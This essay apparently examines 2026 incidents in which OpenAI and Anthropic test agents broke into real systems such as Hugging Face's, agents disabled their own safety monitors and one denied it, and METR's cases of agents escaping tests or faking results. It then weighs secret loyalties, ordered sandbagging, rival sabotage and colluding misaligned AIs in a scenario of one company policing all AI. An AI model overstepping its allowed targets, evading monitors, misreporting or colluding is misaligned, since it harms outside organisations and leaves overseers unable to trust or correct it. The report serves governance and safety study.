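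OpenAI is still searching its records. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI says that in some cases models only used internet access in unintended ways, so the figure is not a count of break-ins. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data, and that Hugging Face was the most severe case OpenAI had found.

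### Misaligned models or badly run tests

OpenAI accepts that its agents were misaligned, but stresses that it wasn't running them as it runs its products. In a later experiment with ExploitGym, it found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This should reassure ChatGPT's customers, but the breach might still have happened if the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, from 700 to 7, because a single agent was responsible for the main chain of break-ins.

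A leader that wanted to disable someone else's AI would also be using its models more as they were used in the test than as they are used in the product, because Vermeer's "hunter/killer" AI would be useless with safeguards that made it refuse to hack. It would still need to attack only the targets its operators had authorised. In July, agents failed to stay within such limits when they attacked Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their task.

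Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had good reason to think that everything they encountered was part of the exercise, and they didn't deliberately try to escape. But they differed in how they responded to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that a system belonged to a real company and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself otherwise, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. The newest, an unreleased research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

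The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on. An AI sent to remove a rogue system might make a mistake similar to Mythos 5's, with nobody there to correct it, because it would have to judge from incomplete evidence whose machine it was on.

Critics have focused on accountability. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier asked why the American authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and argued that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He compared it to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that went out of control. An American court convicted the worm's author even though he hadn't meant to do damage. But he had released the worm on purpose, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents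 contained. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

The incidents also seem to be part of a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Its own staff examined only part of the Hugging Face attack and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. They also had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report, though they say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot and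 might be the last one we get.

The breaches don't show that a leader would fail to stop an outsider's dangerous AI. An attack from outside has no innocent explanation, so security staff would be less likely to dismiss it as part of a test, and Anthropic did catch the GTG-1002 spies. On the other hand, OpenAI could read its own agents' reasoning and switch them off without asking anyone, which it couldn't do with an AI on an outsider's computer. The breaches are fairly strong evidence that good intentions aren't enough to make a leader's AI trustworthy. They are weaker evidence about leaders' ability to detect dangerous AI, since much of the failure came from not using tools the companies already had.

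### Pauses and later findings

Both companies interrupted some of their work in response. Anthropic temporarily halted its cyber evaluations and some training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Under the new rules described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), if an alert suggests that an agent has crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers.

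In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents reached the internet through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and Brotli's developers have since released repaired versions.

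These pauses are evidence that leaders will sometimes delay their work to control dangerous AI, at least when the AI is their own. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or roughly a fifth of a four-month lead over open-weight models. They didn't necessarily shorten the lead by that much, because research continued and the pauses covered different work. But a leader whose AI keeps misbehaving must either give up some of its lead or accept more risk.

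The problems continued after training resumed. In the first week of October, two agents on internal coding jobs disabled or weakened the systems that monitored them, and one then denied doing so, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

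## Who would control a company able to suppress every rival AI

OpenAI and the other leading developers each decide how much of their systems outsiders may examine. As long as several companies have models of similar quality, one that abuses its position risks being exposed by the others. Ajeya Cotra argues in her 2026 essay *Could a company overpower nations?*, on Planned Obsolescence, that if one company pulled far ahead, even governments might be unable to restrain it.

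### How protection turns into dependence

Cotra compares the situation to police needing cars to catch criminals who have them. Software developers already need AI to find and repair flaws before attackers' AI exploits them. Auditors may soon need it to detect fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to follow. If small drones could find and kill anyone anywhere, police might need AI surveillance and drones of their own to prevent murders. Each step is sensible, but a country that takes all of them ends up with a police force and an army that can't work without AI.

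Such a country could currently choose among suppliers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Cotra worries that once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months will represent far more progress.

AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a company with a three-month lead can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as its rival can. If progress became ten times faster and the lead stayed at three months, the company could handle tasks about 83 times as long. The tenfold speed-up is only an illustration, and rivals might shorten the lead by copying or stealing the leader's work.

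If the leading company's AI were far enough ahead, neither human institutions nor other companies' AI could defend against it. The police and the army would depend on one supplier and have no independent way to test what it sold them. Cotra says we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the AI obeyed the company's chief executive instead of the legal chain of command, she argues, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the army.

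Cotra stresses that all this depends on how fast AI improves itself. If the speed-up is modest or takes many years, competitors and governments would have time to respond.

One remedy would be to keep several companies level, which is also what Zuckerberg's balance of power requires. Cotra sees a conflict with safety, because companies in a tighter race have less slack to work on aligning and controlling their systems. Protecting people from a dominant company in this way makes it more likely that some company loses control of its AI. She also thinks it would be difficult to keep the companies precisely level. She is more interested in two legal requirements:

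1. Companies must let anyone buy any model that they use internally.
2. Companies must train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and must have internal controls that make it difficult for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train a model to do otherwise.

A third party would have to verify that companies complied with either rule.

The requirement to sell would deprive a leader of its secret advantage, but it is hard to reconcile with the restricted cyber models of 2026, because it would have let criminals buy Mythos Preview. The rule might lead companies to postpone their own use of a model until it was safe enough to sell. That would slow the leader down, which may be good, but it would also delay defenders.

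### People whose refusal no longer matters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a few people could use AI to seize a state. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and their refusal to follow unethical or illegal orders has limited leaders throughout history. AI systems that replaced these people could be loyal to a single leader.

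Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, because people would scrutinise any system that a government or an army used. But ordinary decisions could still produce that loyalty. In one of its scenarios, a company trains an AI to replace senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. Later, somebody may ask the system to do something unethical but legal, such as giving the next model a secret loyalty.

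A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its official users. The report describes how one could spread:

1. A chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems.
2. The executive orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive.
3. That generation passes the loyalty on to the systems it designs.
4. An army eventually buys one of these systems, which behaves perfectly during testing.

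Building a secret loyalty into an AI would have been very difficult in 2025, because it required a lot of technical work and other employees would probably have noticed. If AI did the research, those employees would no longer be there to notice. Detection methods will also improve, so secret loyalties won't necessarily stay hidden. But outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its models and training data.

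The third mechanism, exclusive access to dangerous capabilities, does not require the army to use AI. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and executives could demand versions without restrictions or monitoring. They could also tell a model to do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimate it. A company with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging their projects. On this account, suppressing rivals can be a step towards seizing power, even if the company describes it as a safety measure.

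In one scenario, a company's AI invents years' worth of technology in months, and the company uses the profits to build factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones to neutralise military and government officials. An attacker might not need to match the country's whole military, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

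These scenarios are invented and, according to the report, require AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. But a company that policed the world's AI would already have some of what a coup requires. The skills that let its AI break into a criminal's server would help it break into military systems, and governments would be used to the company entering other people's computers.

### Safeguards for an AI that polices other AI

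Forethought proposes rules for what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to spread power among more people. Several of these would work well if applied to a company that polices other AI, although Forethought doesn't specifically discuss such a company in its report.

The most useful rule is that AI must follow the law, which Cotra also wants. An AI that reliably followed the law would refuse to sabotage a competitor. It would also refuse to delete a dangerous system from a stranger's server unless the company had a court's permission, as Microsoft and the FBI had in their cases against hackers. Getting permission takes time, but it means a judge sees the evidence before the company acts.

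The report also recommends security that protects against a company's own senior executives. Different teams would control different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and the company would log and review how its staff used AI. It would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places. An auditor could then confirm that the policing AI was the model that had passed inspection, because any later change would alter its fingerprint. A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that was already there when the auditor inspected the model. Finding such a loyalty would take an audit with access to the model's internal workings and, ideally, its training code and data.

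Forethought recommends that armies buy from several independent AI projects, so that one company can't control everything through hidden loyalties in its AI. A police AI needs a similar safeguard. An AI from another company could examine the evidence before anyone disabled a suspicious system. But if the leader were far ahead, the other company's AI might be too weak to notice forged evidence, unless the leader shared its best capabilities. The report describes access by a single actor as the most dangerous arrangement. It recommends giving cyber capabilities first to those who protect critical systems, while several parties check that nobody exploits the flaws instead of repairing them.

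A company that hunts dangerous AI would have a good reason to keep its detection methods secret, because the owners of such systems could otherwise learn to hide them. Police normally keep similar secrets, but ordinary police forces answer to courts and legislatures that don't depend on them for technical advice.

According to the report, a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but they would still help because many people who might seize power would take an easy chance but wouldn't work for years to create one. This is plausible, and it is a reason to put the safeguards in place before any company has such a lead.

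### Benevolent and malicious controllers

Decent people could be in charge of a company with this much power. They would want to stop dangerous systems and leave harmless ones alone. Like the human organisations Bostrom described, they might still hold back because of the law, doubts about their evidence or fear of a mistake they couldn't undo.

A malicious controller wants to keep its position, and any capable rival threatens that. A safe rival may be a greater threat than a dangerous one, because a government could trust it and switch to it. The malicious controller therefore has reason to suppress both, and legal or moral doubts won't stop it. It might block dangerous AI more often than a benevolent controller would.

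So outsiders can't infer good intentions from the fact that a company has suppressed a dangerous system. Suppose one rival system in ten is dangerous. A benevolent leader suppresses 80 per cent of the dangerous systems and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the harmless ones. A malicious leader suppresses every rival system. Outsiders initially think there is a 90 per cent chance that the leader is benevolent. The table shows what they should think after it suppresses a rival.

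| What outsiders know about the suppressed rival | Chance that a benevolent leader would suppress it | Chance that a malicious leader would suppress it | Revised chance that the leader is benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was dangerous | 80% | 100% | 88% |
| They can't tell | 12.5% | 100% | 53% |
| It was harmless | 5% | 100% | 31% |

The 12.5 per cent is the weighted average of a benevolent leader's rates of response to dangerous and harmless rivals (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 5). The revised chance comes from Bayes' rule, which weights each explanation by how likely the event would be if that explanation were true. In the middle row, for example, the revised chance is 0.9 × 0.125 divided by (0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 1).

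These numbers are invented, but in every row, suppressing a rival lowers trust in the leader, even when the rival was dangerous, because a malicious leader was at least as likely to suppress it. A leader would give better evidence of good intentions by tolerating a safe rival strong enough to expose or replace it.

Even that evidence is imperfect, since a malicious leader could spare most harmless rivals to look trustworthy. If it suppressed only one in ten, its abuses would look very much like a benevolent leader's mistakes, and proof that it had suppressed a harmless rival would lower the estimate from 90 to 82 per cent, much less than in the table.

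### When the controllers' AIs make a deal

In the scenarios so far, the leader's AI does what its controllers want. Cotra also considers a scenario in which the American and Chinese armies both depend on badly misaligned AI systems. The two systems could have a reason to cooperate against both governments even if their goals differed.

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025. In one ending, the United States and China each have a superintelligent AI that secretly pursues its own aims. The two AIs negotiate a peace treaty and design a common successor to enforce it. Both governments trust the successor to do so, but it actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals and eventually kills nearly everyone.

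Both AIs could gain more from such a deal than from fighting. Suppose they could fight over resources worth 100, each with an even chance of winning, and the fighting would destroy 30. Each could expect to gain 35 by fighting, or 50 by dividing the resources equally and peacefully. People would get nothing either way. The AIs would need some way to trust each other, which the common successor provides in the scenario. Real AIs might have no such guarantee, or might not want the same resources. But a government that expected its AI to keep the other side's AI in check would be relying on a conflict that both AIs had reason to avoid.

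In the scenario's other ending, developers pause at the last minute and solve alignment, which leaves a small committee in control of superintelligence. Kokotajlo doesn't recommend this either, and called it a "terrifying path" when speaking to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. This ending avoids the bargain between misaligned AIs, but everyone then depends on the committee's intentions.

### A harmless start-up and the checks of 2026

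Suppose a leading company supplies AI to the police and the army, and also monitors the internet for dangerous systems. A start-up releases a cheaper model that protects networks about as well, and the defence ministry asks for a trial. The start-up's model is harmless, but the leading company's chief executive claims that it has tried to copy itself onto other companies' servers. The evidence is a set of logs that the leading company's own AI collected and analysed. The company refuses to publish them, saying they would teach criminals how to avoid detection. That would be a good reason to withhold genuine logs, so outsiders can't tell from the refusal that these are fake.

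If competition law allowed it, the leader could refuse to sell the start-up its models, much as OpenAI decided to do with Cursor. It could warn cloud companies that the start-up's model was dangerous, which they couldn't check, and they might drop the start-up to be safe. Or its AI could illegally break into the start-up's computers and delete the model. Nobody could then test the model, so if no catastrophe followed, the leader could claim to have prevented one.

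The following table applies the checks that existed or were planned at the end of 2026 to this case.

| Check | Who might see the abuse | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's oversight team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board | The board; the accord gives the government no power to enforce it |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Six METR employees | Anthropic; METR can only publish what it finds |
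| OpenAI's outside assessors | Four organisations, if the abuse falls within their assignments | OpenAI; the assessors can only publish, after redactions |
| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | An auditor, if the audit covers the company's actions against rivals | The state, if the abuse breaks a rule it can enforce |
| Meta's board | Directors, if staff or auditors tell them | Directors, but Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect them |

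President Trump and six companies signed the accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" but creates no new legal duties. It asks each company for four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor or evaluator and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

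The accord's wording may also matter in the start-up's case. According to Business Standard, companies must ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in "unintended ways". The chief executive intended this break-in, so the company could argue that its safeguards had worked. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, summarises the commitment more broadly, as covering hacking in general. Under either reading, the start-up couldn't enforce the accord. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy, was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, and its report might lead to something firmer in 2027.

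Auditors who work for the company they audit have a conflict of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, an article about what she sees as a giant loophole in the accord, Avani Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she would profit from stricter requirements.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does and to share their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a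 removal was justified.

These terms are strong enough that an evaluator might well hear about an attack on a start-up. But CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. A company that ran the operation through its lawyers could therefore keep some of the evidence from METR. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

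According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares METR's access to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to stop, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and has no such authority behind it. Publication of METR's findings could still cause an outcry that might lead customers, courts or politicians to act, but only after the start-up had lost its model.

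OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

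The assignments matter even more than the access. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, but in the start-up's case the model would be doing what its developer wanted. Apollo's work covers training data and records of changes to training, so it might uncover a model's secret loyalty to one executive, but it wouldn't normally cover how the company treats competitors.

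Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

An employee who knew about the sabotage could still speak out. But OpenAI fired three safety employees, who later said they feared that the company was retreating from the promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The firings could make other employees more cautious about speaking out, although they don't prove that OpenAI punishes critics. If AI takes over most of the company's research, fewer employees will know about any sabotage.

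Illinois law will at least require audits instead of leaving companies to invite them, but only from 2028, which is late if AI improves as quickly as Cotra fears. Audits also mainly examine a company's past conduct, so they are more likely to lead to punishment for the sabotage than to prevent it.

Directors can question a chief executive, demand documents and, in most companies, dismiss him. At Meta, however, Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the vote, so he can replace directors who oppose him. The independent committee called for in the accord could still warn the public or resign in protest, but it would be a weak restraint on a controlling shareholder determined to go ahead.

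### Would competition, courts and governments be enough?

Many people would find this too pessimistic, because no company in 2026 was close to strong enough to defy everyone else. A start-up that lost its model could show its backups and server records to a rival developer, whose experts would be glad to prove the leader wrong. Even a downloaded model might be good enough to examine this evidence, as it was for Hugging Face. A false accusation would be risky for the leader while other companies have comparable AI, and customers who lost trust in the leader could buy elsewhere.

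The start-up could also sue, and prosecutors could charge the executives who ordered the break-in. States have shown they are willing to confront leading developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court that ruled against a company could impose penalties that no evaluator can.

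Governments can also arrest executives, seize data centres and cut off electricity, and AI companies in 2026 had no armies to resist them. Anyone who claims that a company could overpower a state has to explain how the company would become able to withstand these measures.

Cotra and Forethought reply that the company would first gain a huge lead and make the state dependent on it. The opposing view is therefore convincing for the near future but much less convincing for a period of rapid AI self-improvement. California sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is fast for a government. If research were ten times faster, AI would advance as much in those four months as it now does in 40. A court would also need experts who could check the company's evidence, and the best experts might all be copies of the company's own AI.

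A government might not want to restrain the company. It could share the company's interest in suppressing foreign rivals, or want the AI for itself. Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026) discusses how the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The designation is good evidence that a state can put great pressure on a leading developer. But the department used that pressure against limits on its own use of AI, and it could do so partly because other companies sold comparable models.
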